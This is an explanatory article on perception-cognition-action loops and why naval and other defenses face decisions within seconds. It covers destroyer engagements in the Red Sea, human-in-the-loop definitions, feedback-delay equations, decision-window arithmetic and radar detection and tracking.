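# Perception-cognition-action loops and the demand for weapons that act within seconds

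## What a perception-cognition-action loop is

A perception-cognition-action loop is the cycle in which a person or machine senses something, decides how to respond, acts, and senses what the action changed. A person crossing a busy road repeats the cycle several times before reaching the other side. In some military engagements the whole cycle has to finish within seconds, and militaries give this as a reason for letting machines run some or all of it.

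A warship under missile attack shows the parts of the loop clearly. In early 2024 the American destroyer USS Mason was in the southern Red Sea, where the Houthis, a Yemeni militia, were firing anti-ship ballistic missiles at merchant ships and occasionally at warships. Its captain, Commander Justin Smith, told CBS's *60 Minutes* that his crew sees such a missile one to two minutes before it would arrive, and that he then has 9 to 15 seconds to decide what the ship will do (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*).

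In this engagement, perception is the ship's sensors detecting the missile and the watch team tracking it from the combat information center, the room from which the crew fights the ship. Cognition is answering a few questions. Nieberg (2024), in *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*, reports that the captain of another destroyer, USS Carney, listed three for reporters: whether the missile is inbound, whether it is inside the envelope (the region the ship's weapons can reach), and whether anyone on deck could get hurt when the ship fires. CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* adds the choice of weapon. Action is the launch, often of a Standard missile, an interceptor that can cost as much as $4 million. The crew then looks for the intercept, and if the threat is still coming, the loop starts again with less time left.

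The Carney's captain estimated that the process took 9 to 20 seconds "from start to finish", while Smith's estimate of 9 to 15 seconds covers his own decision. Both are officers' spoken estimates rather than figures from a ship's logs, so the difference between them means little, but both are a matter of seconds. Similar engagements have continued. CENTCOM (2026), the US command for the Middle East, reported that Iranian forces launched missiles, drones and small boats at the Mason and two other destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz on 7 May 2026, and hit none of them. A fourth destroyer, USS Spruance, shot down twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles on its 2026 deployment, according to Bahtic (2026), in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*.

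### The loop in people and in machines

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (Cummings, 2017), a Chatham House paper, describes the perception-cognition-action loop in both people and machines. People perceive something in the world around them, think about what to do, weigh the options and decide to act. A machine with artificial intelligence does something similar. Its sensors take in the surroundings, its algorithms search for a good course of action and check it, and the program picks one.

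Between sensing its surroundings and choosing an action, the machine needs what Cummings calls a world model, a reconstruction of those surroundings inside the computer. Any autonomous system that operates among moving things must build such a model and keep updating it. How well the system works depends on how accurate the model is and how promptly the system updates it.

The burden varies across her examples. A drone can navigate open sky with maps of preferred routes, obstacles and no-fly zones, a radar that indicates which altitudes are clear, and GPS coordinates for the destination. A driverless car has to track every nearby vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist and predict where each will be a few seconds later. It cannot compute all of that exactly in time to act, so it estimates using probabilities.

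A ship defending itself has fewer objects to model than a car in traffic, but they move much faster and an enemy has reason to disguise them. The admiral CBS interviewed said a Houthi ballistic missile travels at about 3,000 miles an hour. At that speed, a position measured two seconds ago is off by more than two and a half kilometers unless the system projects the missile's path forward.

### Skill, rule, knowledge and expertise

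How quickly someone completes the loop depends on the kind of thinking the cognition step requires. Cummings sorts that thinking into four levels, ordered by how much uncertainty each handles. The lower three come from Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, who set them out in 1983 in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*. He wanted to describe how the staff of highly automated industrial plants behave, from daily routine to unforeseen accidents. Cummings added expertise as the top level and made uncertainty an explicit part of the scheme.

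She uses flying to explain the levels. Keeping the aircraft where it should be is a matter of skill. Student pilots spend most of their training learning to read dials and gauges and to adjust the controls quickly, until they do it more or less automatically. When a fire light comes on, the pilot first stabilizes the aircraft, which still relies on skill, and then follows rules by looking up the right procedure in the manual, because there are too many possible faults for anyone to remember every remedy.

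People reason from knowledge when no procedure fits the situation. In 2009 US Airways Flight 1549 hit birds after taking off from LaGuardia and lost both engines. The captain thought through whether he could reach an airport, then landed the aircraft on the Hudson River. All 155 people aboard survived. Expertise builds on this reasoning and adds judgment, intuition and a quick reading of the situation. Experts tend to decide in what Cummings calls a "fast and frugal manner", because they do not have time to compare every possible plan.

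She also ranks the levels by how well they suit machines. Skills are the easiest to automate, given the right sensors, because they are repetitive and the control they need can be described mathematically. Rules are also good candidates, since they have the if-then form of a program. Her example is the Global Hawk, a large military drone that can land itself if it loses its communications link. When she wrote, nobody had shown that it could reason through every situation it might meet.

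Rasmussen warned against reading the scheme as a ladder. The levels interact, and where skill ends and rule-following begins depends on a person's training and attention. His earlier account also conflicts with one part of the parallel between pilots and autopilots. Cummings describes an autopilot as a feedback system that compares the actual state of the aircraft with the intended one and corrects the difference. Rasmussen thought that people rarely perform skilled movements that way. In rapid sequences the senses are too slow to correct each movement, so a trained person runs a practiced pattern without waiting for feedback, which engineers call feedforward control, and uses the senses mainly to keep an internal map of the surroundings up to date. He cites an experiment by the psychologist Richard Pew in which people tracked a signal that swung back and forth. Somewhere between half a swing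 and one full swing per second, they stopped correcting errors and started generating the pattern themselves. Much of a skilled person's speed therefore comes from prediction, and a person whose internal map is wrong will make mistakes at the same speed.

Rasmussen also distinguished between signals, signs and symbols. The same indication on a display can be any of the three, depending on what the person looking at it intends and expects. A signal is raw data about position and time that guides a movement. A sign is a cue that triggers a stored rule. A symbol is something the person can reason with, because they connect it to an idea of how the system works.

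He illustrates this with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. One operator told Congress that he had interpreted a gauge through the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents that the plant's designers had anticipated. He treated the reading as a sign when he needed to treat it as a symbol. A colleague testified that the crew had kept looking for the proper procedure, which nobody had written. A dot closing on a warship can mislead in the same way. A crew that treats it as a sign starts the drill for an inbound missile. Treating it as a symbol means asking what else might fly like that, which takes longer.

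### What follows from "within seconds"

Cummings writes that skills, the lowest level in her account, depend on a tight coupling of perception, cognition and action, which effectively means that "actions must typically come within seconds of a stimulus". Her example is flying an aircraft. She is describing how trained sensory-motor behavior works and does not offer this as an argument for autonomous weapons.

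Her material could easily be used to argue for automating missile engagements, though the argument would rest on a weak assumption, that any task that must be done in seconds is a skill. The reasoning would be that missile engagements last seconds, people use skills for what they do in seconds, and skills are the easiest thing to automate, so a machine should run the engagement. But a pilot's correction is quick because training has made it automatic, whereas a missile's deadline is imposed from outside and can apply to any sort of task, including one that no amount of practice will make routine.

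Cummings puts weapons release near the other end of the scale. She says experts can assess a situation quickly, and she gives "weapons release" as an example of a setting where time is that short. She argues that the key question for any autonomous system with such a task is whether it can resolve ambiguity well enough to produce acceptable outcomes. She thought a drone could conceivably hit a fixed target on a military base with a high probability of success, but she did not think it could establish that it had found a particular person and that its weapon would kill nobody else.

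She gave that answer in January 2017 and supported it with image classifiers of the time. One of them named objects correctly in 15.8 percent of cases across some 22,000 categories, a figure that does not show what machines can recognize now. Her point about the structure of the task, that uncertainty calls for judgment from a person or a machine, does not depend on those numbers.

One engagement can therefore need both the speed of a skill and the judgment of an expert. Perhaps most of the time, the object on the Mason's displays is what it appears to be, and a well-drilled crew can check it and fire. On another day it might be a friendly aircraft or an airliner, and the crew would have to make a judgment under real uncertainty in the same few seconds. The case for weapons that act within seconds depends on whether a person, a machine, or some division of labor between them can provide both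 speed and judgment in the time available.

### Two related cycles

Robotics has a cycle that looks almost identical, called sense-plan-act, which was the dominant design for robot software until about 1985. Gat (1998) explains in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that information flowed only one way, from the sensors to a world model, then to a plan, then to the motors. Planning was slow, so the world could change before the robot acted, making the plan outdated. According to lecture notes from Stanford University, the motor-control software also had no direct access to sensor data. Some engineers responded by dropping the plan and connecting sensors closely to motors. Their robots moved far faster, but one that kept no memory could run into a wall that its sonar had momentarily failed to detect. Several groups then independently arrived at the same compromise: a fast layer that reacts, a slow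 layer that deliberates, and a layer between them that chooses which reaction to use. A perception-cognition-action loop is a looser idea than any of these designs. It describes what a person or machine does, including sensing the result, however the parts inside connect.

The OODA loop is a military concept that John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, named after observing, orienting, deciding and acting. He used it to argue that the side that completes the cycle faster wins. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he was using the phrase by the mid-1970s and still described a plain sequence of four steps as late as 1989. The well-known diagram came later; *The OODA Loop and Lean* dates the sketch to 28 June 1995. In the version in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, orientation includes genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experience and new information. Lines marked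 "implicit guidance and control" run from orientation directly to observation and to action, so a person can act without making an explicit decision, much as Rasmussen's skilled operator does. Observation corresponds roughly to perception, and orientation and decision together to cognition. Boyd was interested in a contest between two sides, each with its own loop, whereas a perception-cognition-action loop can belong to a pilot with no opponent.

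### Automated, autonomous, and the place of the person

Cummings distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones by how they reason. An automated system follows fixed if-then rules and, barring a fault, always gives the same output for the same input. An autonomous system reasons from probabilities, so its behavior may vary slightly even when the input is the same.

The US government instead defines autonomous weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how the machine reasons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the 2012 version of the directive used "human operator" where the new one uses "operator". The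 change makes little difference, since the glossary defines an operator as a person.

The two usages can classify the same weapon in opposite ways. A ship's gun that fires, by fixed rules, at anything approaching above a certain speed is automated in Cummings's sense. Yet once a sailor switches it on, it selects its own targets, so it is an autonomous weapon system under the directive. Conversely, a drone might recognize vehicles with a probabilistic classifier and then wait for an operator to choose one. Cummings would call its reasoning autonomous, but the directive would class the drone as semi-autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and some of that disagreement is between usages like these. It helps to keep "automated" for systems that follow fixed rules and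 "autonomous weapon system" for weapons that select and engage targets on their own, while recognizing that one weapon can be both.

A separate set of terms describes the person's role. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it attacks. The Mason's engagements worked this way, according to its captain. The nearest formal category is the Department of Defense's semi-autonomous weapon system, which is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The match is loose because the category also covers homing missiles that lock on after launch, when the operator has already made the choice. A person in the loop may not see the target or have long to think. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, count a fighter pilot as having meaningful control even when the pilot has only seconds to decide whether to fire at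 an aircraft beyond visual range and relies entirely on information from sensors and computers.

With a human on the loop, the system attacks unless a supervising person stops it. The directive's term for this is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, one designed so that operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A human is out of the loop when no person can observe and correct the system in time.

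Because this last definition includes the words "in time", a weapon can have a supervisor, a clear display and a working stop button and still leave the human out of the loop if the engagement ends before the supervisor has understood it. For example, a supervisor who needs ten seconds to recognize a mistake cannot correct it during an eight-second engagement.

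## Why the loop has a deadline of seconds

Steering an aircraft can impose a deadline of seconds, because a late correction can make an error bigger. An incoming missile can also impose one, because the defender has to respond before it arrives.

### When corrections arrive late

Cummings observed that skilled control, such as flying, requires actions within seconds of a stimulus. The simplest equation for a delayed correction shows where that requirement comes from:

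x′(t) = −k x(t − T)

Here x is an error, such as how many degrees a drone's wings are off level, and x′ is the rate at which the error changes. The pilot corrects the error at a rate of k times its size. If k is 1 per second, a 10-degree error leads to a correction of 10 degrees per second. But the pilot sees a picture that is T seconds old, so the correction at any moment is based on the error T seconds earlier.

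Without a delay, the error shrinks smoothly at any correction strength k, and faster when k is larger. Once there is a delay T, the outcome depends on the product kT. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) sets out the cases for k = 1, and rescaling time extends them to any k. When kT is at most 1/e (about 0.37), the error shrinks steadily to zero. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the aircraft overshoots and rocks from side to side, but the swings die away. Above π/2, each swing is larger than the one before.

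The limit of π/2 is easy to check. At the limit the swings neither grow nor shrink, so the error follows a cosine curve, x = cos(ωt), where ω sets how fast it swings. Putting this into the equation gives ω sin(ωt) = k cos(ωt − ωT). The two sides match only if ω equals k and the delay shifts the cosine by a quarter of a cycle, which means ωT = π/2. So kT = π/2. The pilot's strongest correction, meant for the moment of greatest tilt, then takes effect as the wings pass through level and tilts them the other way.

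With a delay of 0.25 seconds, k can reach about 6.3 per second before the swings start to grow, compared with only about 0.79 per second with a delay of 2 seconds. These delays are illustrative, not measurements of any drone's link.

Suppose a drone has been flying 10 degrees off level, and its pilot corrects by rolling it back at 1 degree per second for each degree of tilt shown on the screen. With the quarter-second delay, the drone is within half a degree of level after three seconds and never overshoots. With the two-second delay, the same technique brings the drone level after one second, but the screen still shows a 10-degree tilt, so the pilot keeps correcting. A second later the drone is tilted 10 degrees the other way. That tilt grows to 15 degrees, and the next swing, back in the original direction, reaches about 21.

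A remote pilot can avoid this by correcting more gently, but the aircraft then takes longer to level. The strongest correction that avoids any overshoot takes about seven seconds to reduce a 10-degree tilt to 1 degree with the two-second delay, and less than one second with the quarter-second delay. Seven seconds is too long when gusts arrive every second or two. The usual remedy is to put the fast loop on the aircraft. An onboard autopilot keeps the wings level, and the remote pilot sends it headings and altitudes, which can tolerate a longer delay.

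The equation leaves out the time an aircraft takes to respond to its controls, which makes the loop less stable, and a practiced pilot's ability to anticipate, which makes it more stable. It also assumes one fixed delay. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) argues that a loop is more stable when its correction draws on a mix of older and newer information than when all the information is equally old, so the π/2 limit need not hold exactly for a loop with mixed delays.

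Keeping an aircraft level takes constant corrections, each depending on the result of the last, so a delay disrupts all of them. Approving a target is a single decision, and a link with a two-second delay only makes it two seconds later. A drone can therefore stabilize itself and still wait for a person's approval, so the need for fast stabilization has little bearing on who should choose a target. Whether two seconds is too long to wait depends on how soon the target will move or the threat will arrive.

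### From first detection to the decision window

For an approaching threat, most of the arithmetic is subtraction. The time budget starts when a sensor first detects the threat. It ends when the threat reaches the closest point at which the defender can still safely stop it. The defender spends part of that time forming a track and identifying the object, and the interceptor's flight uses up another part. What remains is the decision window:

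decision window = (detection range − interception range) ÷ threat speed − tracking and identification time − interception range ÷ interceptor speed

The formula assumes that the threat flies straight at the defender at a constant speed.

Take an invented ship with a radar 20 meters above the water, and an invented missile flying 5 meters above the waves. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is fairly close. From a height h, the line of sight touches the sea at a distance of √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it really is. With heights in meters and distances in kilometers, the formula becomes 4.12√h. The radar and the missile each have a horizon, and the radar can first detect the missile when the two horizons meet:

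4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 27.6 km

That is a typical upper limit. Unusual layers of air can carry radar signals farther, and a real radar may need longer to distinguish a small missile from the sea waves.

Suppose the ship must stop the missile 5 kilometers away, its interceptor averages 700 meters per second, and the crew and their equipment need 10 seconds to track and identify the missile. The table shows the calculation for a missile somewhat slower than sound and for one traveling at about two and a half times the speed of sound.

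| Step in the invented example | Missile at 280 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time budget: flight from 27.6 km to 5 km | 80.8 s | 26.6 s |
| Less tracking and identification | 10 s | 10 s |
| Less interceptor flight to 5 km | 7.1 s | 7.1 s |
| Decision window | 63.7 s | 9.5 s |

The faster missile travels about three times as fast as the slower one and leaves less than a sixth of the time to decide, a little over 9 seconds instead of about 64. Tracking, identification and the interceptor's flight take 17 seconds in both cases, which is a modest share of the 81 seconds available against the slower missile but most of the 27 available against the faster one. If a missile flew at about 1,320 meters per second, these steps would take up all the available time, and the crew would have to launch as soon as they had identified it.

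The example also assumes that the first interceptor works. Suppose the crew want time for a second shot and need 5 seconds to see whether the first one hit. They still have about 47 seconds to decide on the first launch against the slower missile. But they get only one shot at the faster missile, because leaving time for a second would mean launching the first when the missile was almost 34 kilometers away, before it had come over the horizon.

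Published figures are similar. Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem* considers a missile flying at the speed of sound that radar detects 56 kilometers away. If the defending system takes 10 seconds to react, the missile travels 3.43 kilometers in that time. At 850 meters per second, it would travel 8.5 kilometers. A US Navy training text, *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, puts the time between first detecting an anti-ship cruise missile and engaging it at less than a minute. It gives speeds of Mach 0.9 (nine tenths of the speed of sound) for slower missiles and Mach 2 or more for faster ones.

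One real engagement took longer. In 2016 the USS Mason detected, tracked and intercepted a cruise missile off Yemen in about 90 seconds, according to two unnamed Pentagon officials quoted in Stars and Stripes' *Aegis defense system helped stop missile attack on USS Mason*. That is close to the 81-second budget for the slower hypothetical missile, but the match may be a coincidence, since the real missile's speed and distance are unknown here.

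### Speed is only part of the deadline

The ballistic missiles that the Mason faced in 2024 were much faster than either of the invented missiles. Yet its captain had one to two minutes of warning, according to Rev's transcript, which is more than the faster invented missile would give. The ballistic missiles would travel roughly 80 to 160 kilometers in that time. A ballistic missile climbs high and comes down from above, so the horizon hides it for much less of its flight, and a slower missile that stays close to the water can leave less time.

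For the same reason, how very fast weapons affect the deadline depends on how they fly. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) warn of cycle times that "approach zero" when forces launch or defend against hypersonic weapons, usually defined as those that fly at least five times the speed of sound. They offer no figures, and the claim holds only in some situations. A weapon flying 20 kilometers up would come over the invented ship's horizon about 600 kilometers away. At 1,700 meters per second, it would take nearly six minutes to arrive. If the ship's radar could detect it only at 100 kilometers, the crew would have about one minute. If the weapon also turned on the way, they might have to wait to learn where it was going.

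The captain of the Mason had 9 to 15 seconds to decide, at most a quarter of the warning time. He did not explain how the rest was spent, but tracking, identification and the interceptor's flight all have to fit into it.

### Several threats at once

The invented example so far has one crew facing one missile. Boord and Hoffman describe a simultaneous raid as one in which missiles approach from different directions and arrive together. If one person judges four such missiles in turn, that person has a quarter of the window for each. In the example, that is about 16 seconds per missile at 280 meters per second and about 2.4 seconds at 850.

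Even this is generous, since it assumes that the ship can track and identify all four at once. If it had to spend 10 seconds on each in turn, it could not finish with two of the faster missiles, because they leave only 19.5 seconds for tracking, identification and decision together.

A saturation attack sends more missiles than the defenders have time to judge. If a careful judgment takes 5 seconds, one person can judge 12 of the slower missiles in the time available, but only one of the faster ones. More interceptors do not raise this limit, but more people may, if they can divide the threats between them without missing one or firing at the same one twice.

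The timing of the missiles matters as much as their number. If the four fast missiles came over the horizon 10 seconds apart, each would have a separate window of just over 9 seconds. The crew would then have almost four times as long to judge each one.

In one mixed attack during an earlier Red Sea deployment, the destroyer USS Spruance shot down three anti-ship ballistic missiles and several other threats, according to The War Zone's *Navy Just Disclosed How Many Of Each Of Its Surface To Air*. Dividing one time window equally among the threats suits such a fight poorly, because a ballistic missile and a slow drone that appear together have different deadlines. The crew also needs time to work out which is more urgent.

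A crew can also make one decision for a whole group. If four objects approach in formation from a known launch area, the commander may approve firing at all of them. That restores the full window, but the crew no longer checks each object separately and so may miss a mistake about one of them.

### Minutes, seconds, and less than a reaction

Outside naval warfare, the time available varies widely. For rockets and mortar bombs, a simple flight-time calculation gives a reasonable estimate. Without air resistance, an unpowered projectile launched at 45 degrees would stay in the air for √(2R/g) seconds, where R is its range in meters and g is 9.8 m/s². At a range of 5 kilometers, this is about 32 seconds. Mortars usually fire more steeply, so their bombs stay up longer.

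The times below run until the threat arrives, so each is longer than the time budget. The row for the Mason uses its captain's estimate, and the sea-skimming row continues the invented example. The times for the rocket, the mortar bomb and the short-range ballistic missile come from the formula. The remaining rows use rounded general figures for speed, distance or flight time, which are accurate enough to distinguish minutes from seconds.

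| Threat | Conditions | Time until arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | Whole flight | About 30 minutes |
| Short-range ballistic missile | 300 km range, whole flight | About 4 minutes |
| Anti-ship ballistic missile | First seen by the USS Mason | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Sea-skimming missile | First seen at 27.6 km, at 280 or 850 m/s | 99 or 33 seconds |
| Artillery rocket | 20 km range, whole flight | About 64 seconds |
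| Small drone | Noticed at 1 km, at 20 m/s | 50 seconds |
| Mortar bomb | 5 km range, whole flight | About 32 seconds |
| Guided anti-tank missile | Fired from 2 km, at 250 m/s | 8 seconds |
| Tank shell | Fired from 2 km, at 1,600 m/s | About 1.3 seconds |
| Rocket-propelled grenade | Fired from 100 m, at 250 m/s | 0.4 seconds |

Defenders have minutes to respond to long-range ballistic missiles. People can consult one another in that time, though warning centers need part of it to confirm the launch and may need more to find and brief leaders. Crews defending ships, or defending against rockets and mortars, have seconds to a minute or two. A person can approve a response in that time if the crew has prepared and the attack is small.

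Small drones are slow, so the deadline depends almost entirely on how far away the drone is when someone notices it. At 20 meters per second, a drone that a soldier spots at 1 kilometer arrives in 50 seconds, and one that comes over a roof 100 meters away arrives in 5 seconds.

Shots at armored vehicles can leave too little time for a person to respond. A grenade fired from 100 meters away leaves 0.4 seconds for the whole response, including the defensive weapon's own movement. People need about a quarter of a second just to press a button when an expected light comes on, so no one can look at the grenade and approve a response. Crews with a system that shoots down incoming rounds therefore make the decision beforehand, by switching the system on. The guided missile is a borderline case. Its 8 seconds would let an alert crew release smoke or reverse behind a wall, but only if they notice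 the launch.

"Within seconds" therefore covers very different situations. Requiring a person to approve each shot amounts to having no defense if there is only half a second to respond, but may weaken the defense only slightly if there are 60 seconds. Anyone who argues from speed needs to specify the threat, how far away the defender detects it and how many may arrive together.

### How defenders buy time

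Each extra kilometer of detection range adds 3.6 seconds of warning against the slower invented missile and 1.2 seconds against the faster one. Raising the ship's radar from 20 to 40 meters would extend the horizon by 7.6 kilometers and add about 9 seconds against the faster missile, almost doubling the decision window. But the distance to the horizon grows with the square root of the radar's height, so each added meter of mast helps less than the one before, and there is a limit to how tall a mast a ship can carry.

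An aircraft can fly much higher, and from 3,000 meters the horizon for the same missile is about 235 kilometers away. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) concluded that defending against cruise missiles aimed at land targets required airborne radars or some other network of cooperating sensors, because hills or the horizon could hide the missile from a single radar on a ship or on the ground. The study added that a sensor alone is not enough for a defense. The track still has to reach a weapon that can use it, and a slow handover uses up some of the time gained.

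Warning can also come before a launch. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the carrier group in the Red Sea, told CBS that his sailors would detect a Houthi reconnaissance drone and then see an attack five or ten minutes later, according to Rev's transcript. Those minutes let them get people into position and work out which ships and aircraft were nearby before a missile appeared, although they could not tell from the drone which missile would come or from where.

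Layered defense uses early detection to create more than one chance to stop a missile. Bath (2020) writes in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* that the most effective defense generally has several layers using different technologies. Long-range weapons engage first, then weapons that protect a wider area, then the ship's own close defenses. The last layer combines weapons that destroy the missile with electronic measures that confuse it. Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, then the US Navy's director of surface warfare, described the arrangement in the Red Sea as "distant, close in, and in between", according to Air University's *Admiral Success of Red Sea Operations Are a Tribute to Sailors Systems*.

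Suppose that, in the invented example, an aircraft detects the faster missile at 150 kilometers and the ship can use that track to intercept it at 40 kilometers. The crew then has about 62 seconds to decide on the first launch. If the interceptor misses, they have another 34 seconds to notice the miss and fire again for an interception at 5 kilometers. With the ship's radar alone, they had just over 9 seconds and no second attempt.

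Outer layers of defense reduce how often a crew faces the final deadline, but they don't give the crew more time when it does. In early 2024 an American destroyer used its close-in gun to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that was a mile away. Rev's transcript does not give the missile's speed, but at 280 meters per second it would have been less than six seconds from the ship. More layers also bring more sensors, and Bath notes that a combat system has to merge their data into one usable picture. If two sensors report one missile as two, the crew may waste some of its time on a missile that does not exist.

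Defenders can also shorten the steps that use up the time. Ousborne (1993) called more automation of sensors, weapons and fire control essential for reducing reaction time, along with displays that let commanders direct and monitor the system. By then the US Navy had begun a program to link the sensors and weapons on its ships into an automated defense against several targets at once (Prengaman, 2001). Cutting tracking and identification from 10 seconds to 5 would lengthen the decision window against the faster invented missile from 9.5 seconds to 14.5. Such automation can give the person more time to decide, as long as the faster identification is just as reliable.

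Crews can also do some of their thinking before the missile appears. The USS Carney carried out 51 engagements in six months, and its captain said afterward that the crew had been using "pre-planned responses" and that their actions had become instinctive (Stancy, *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*). A crew with a prepared response has already decided which weapon to use and who gives the order, so during the engagement they mainly have to check that the object is the kind of threat the plan was written for. The captain also said that every encounter was different, so that check still took some of the 9 to 20 seconds he had.

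## Perception: detecting and tracking a threat

The crew and equipment of the hypothetical ship have 10 seconds to track and identify a missile. In that time, the radar has to pick the missile's echo out of the noise, join several echoes into a track and estimate where the missile is going. A person or a program also has to work out what the object is. Each of these steps is more reliable with more time.

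### Picking out an echo

A radar sends out pulses and measures the power that returns from each cell, a small patch of distance and direction. The receiver also picks up random noise, so even an empty cell contains some power. The radar reports a detection when the power in a cell exceeds a threshold. As MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Detection of Targets in Noise and Pulse Compression Techniques* explains, noise alone will sometimes cross that threshold and cause a false alarm. Lowering the threshold raises the hit rate (the share of real echoes detected) but also raises the false-alarm rate.

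For a steady echo and a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the university text *matched filter* gives the signal needed for a 90 percent hit rate as 13.2 decibels, or about 21 times the noise. Real echoes flicker as the object turns, which makes detection harder. In a common model of a flickering echo, the hit rate D depends on the false-alarm rate F and the signal-to-noise ratio S:

D = F^(1/(1 + S))

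The table applies this to a hypothetical radar that checks a million cells on each sweep and receives an echo averaging 20 times the noise.

| False-alarm rate per cell | Hit rate per sweep | False alarms per sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 52% | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 64% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 72% | 1,000 |

According to the same MIT course, adding the returns from ten pulses together in the right way improves the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold. A radar that sends a thousand pulses a second collects ten of them in a hundredth of a second, but the more time it spends on one direction, the less it has for the others.

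The noise level also changes from place to place, so many radars set the threshold for each cell from the average power in the cells around it. At the edge of a rain cloud, the sudden jump in power can cause false alarms. A nearby object can also raise the threshold enough to hide a weaker echo, which is a particular problem in a saturation attack.

### Waiting for another look

Combining whole sweeps takes longer. A common rule, which IEEE's *Radar tracking* calls M-of-N, starts a tentative track when M detections fit together over N successive sweeps. If the invented radar uses the lowest threshold in the table and requires two detections in three sweeps, it catches 81 percent of real objects, and the false-alarm rate for a single cell falls from one in a thousand to about three in a million. A single sweep with that false-alarm rate would catch only 55 percent.

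If each sweep takes 2 seconds, the third look comes 4 seconds after the first, and the faster hypothetical missile has flown 3.4 kilometers by then. About half the time, the first two looks are enough and the track starts after 2 seconds. But the missile moves 1.7 kilometers between sweeps, so the radar must search many cells for the next detection. If it searches 100 cells at the lowest threshold, noise alone will produce a false match almost 10 percent of the time. The single-cell figure is therefore a best case, and a real tracker may need a higher threshold or a third detection.

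*An Amateur Drone Surveillance System Based on Cognitive Internet of Things* (2017) treats the choice of when to raise an alert as "quickest detection", a branch of optimal stopping theory. After each radar return, the system either raises the alert or waits for another. In the standard version, it keeps a running score of the evidence and raises the alert when the score passes a set level. As that level increases, the delay grows roughly in proportion and the average time between false alarms grows exponentially, so each tenfold cut in false alarms adds about the same delay. That delay is worth accepting for a radar with minutes to spare but may be too long for one with seconds.

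*Early UAV Detection Using 5G NR LEO Downlinks for Passive ISAC* (2026) field-tested a way of detecting drones from satellite signals that bounce off them. A neural-network version took 1.0 seconds on average to raise an alert, compared with 1.6 seconds for an exhaustive search, and both ended with a correct detection in 92.9 percent of 2,048 attempts. The network's first estimate was wrong in 51 attempts, and later checks corrected 50 of those. The network also raised 3 false alerts in 3,000 trials in which any alert would have been false. If a system made such decisions back to back, at about 1.4 seconds each, it would raise a false alert roughly every 23 minutes. The results come from one measurement session. In that session, the network's speed advantage over a simpler adaptive method was not statistically significant.

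### From detections to a track

Once a track exists, the tracker predicts where the object will be on the next sweep and looks for a detection within a surrounding region called a gate. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Tracking and Parameter Estimation* (2008) explains that a smaller gate is less likely to contain two detections but more likely to miss an object that turns.

If a detection falls inside the gate, the tracker moves its estimate part of the way toward the new measurement:

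new estimate = prediction + α × (measurement − prediction)

With α, the weight given to the measurement, at 0.3, a predicted distance of 20,000 meters and a measured distance of 20,100 give a new estimate of 20,030. A small α smooths out noise but makes the track slow to follow a turn. A Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, adjusts this weight according to the expected errors in the prediction and the measurement. If no detection arrives, the tracker can continue the track using predictions alone, which engineers call coasting. After several missed sweeps, it drops the track.

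Tracking systems estimate a missile's speed and direction from changes in its position, so early estimates can be poor. A radar beam one degree wide is about 480 meters across at 27.6 kilometers, where the invented ship first detects the missile. MIT's rule of thumb is that a radar can locate an echo to about a tenth of the beam's width at typical detection levels, or 48 meters here. Two such measurements 2 seconds apart give the missile's sideways speed with an error of about 34 meters per second. Over the half minute before the faster missile arrives, that error adds up to roughly a kilometer, so the crew may not yet know whether the missile is heading for their ship or a neighboring one. A third measurement halves the error.

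A sea-skimming missile may be hard to locate accurately, even with many measurements. The radar receives one echo directly from the missile and another that has bounced off the water. Together, the echoes can bias the measured angle, and averaging many measurements with the same bias does not remove it.

A phased-array radar steers its beam electronically, so it can update a track more often than a rotating antenna can. A technique called track-before-detect adds up weak echoes along every plausible path before testing whether an object is there. It can find fainter objects, but it needs more computing power and a longer observation.

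### Combining sensors

Radars usually measure distance better than direction, while cameras measure direction well and distance poorly. Sensor fusion combines their measurements, giving more weight to the more accurate one. If the radar's sideways error is 48 meters and a camera's is 20, and the errors are independent, the combined error is about 18 meters. But if the two sensors have measured different objects, the combined position may be where neither object is.

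Passing an object from one sensor to another also takes time. *Introduction to Drone Detection Radar with Emphasis on Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) divides the delay into the radar's detection time, the communication time, and the time the camera needs to find and then identify the object. If the radar takes seconds to report, the drone may have left the camera's view. For example, a camera with a 2-degree view covers a width of about 105 meters at a distance of 3 kilometers. A drone crossing that view at 50 meters per second moves 100 meters in 2 seconds, so a camera centered on the old position would miss it. Predicting the drone's path can prevent this if the track is good enough.

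### What an identification signal shows

A radar track shows how an object is moving but not who owns it. Identification friend or foe (IFF) addresses this by having the ship transmit a coded radio question, which a transponder on the aircraft answers automatically. In the encrypted military modes, a valid reply requires a secret key that friendly forces share and change regularly. Airliners reply in civilian modes instead, with a code and usually their altitude.

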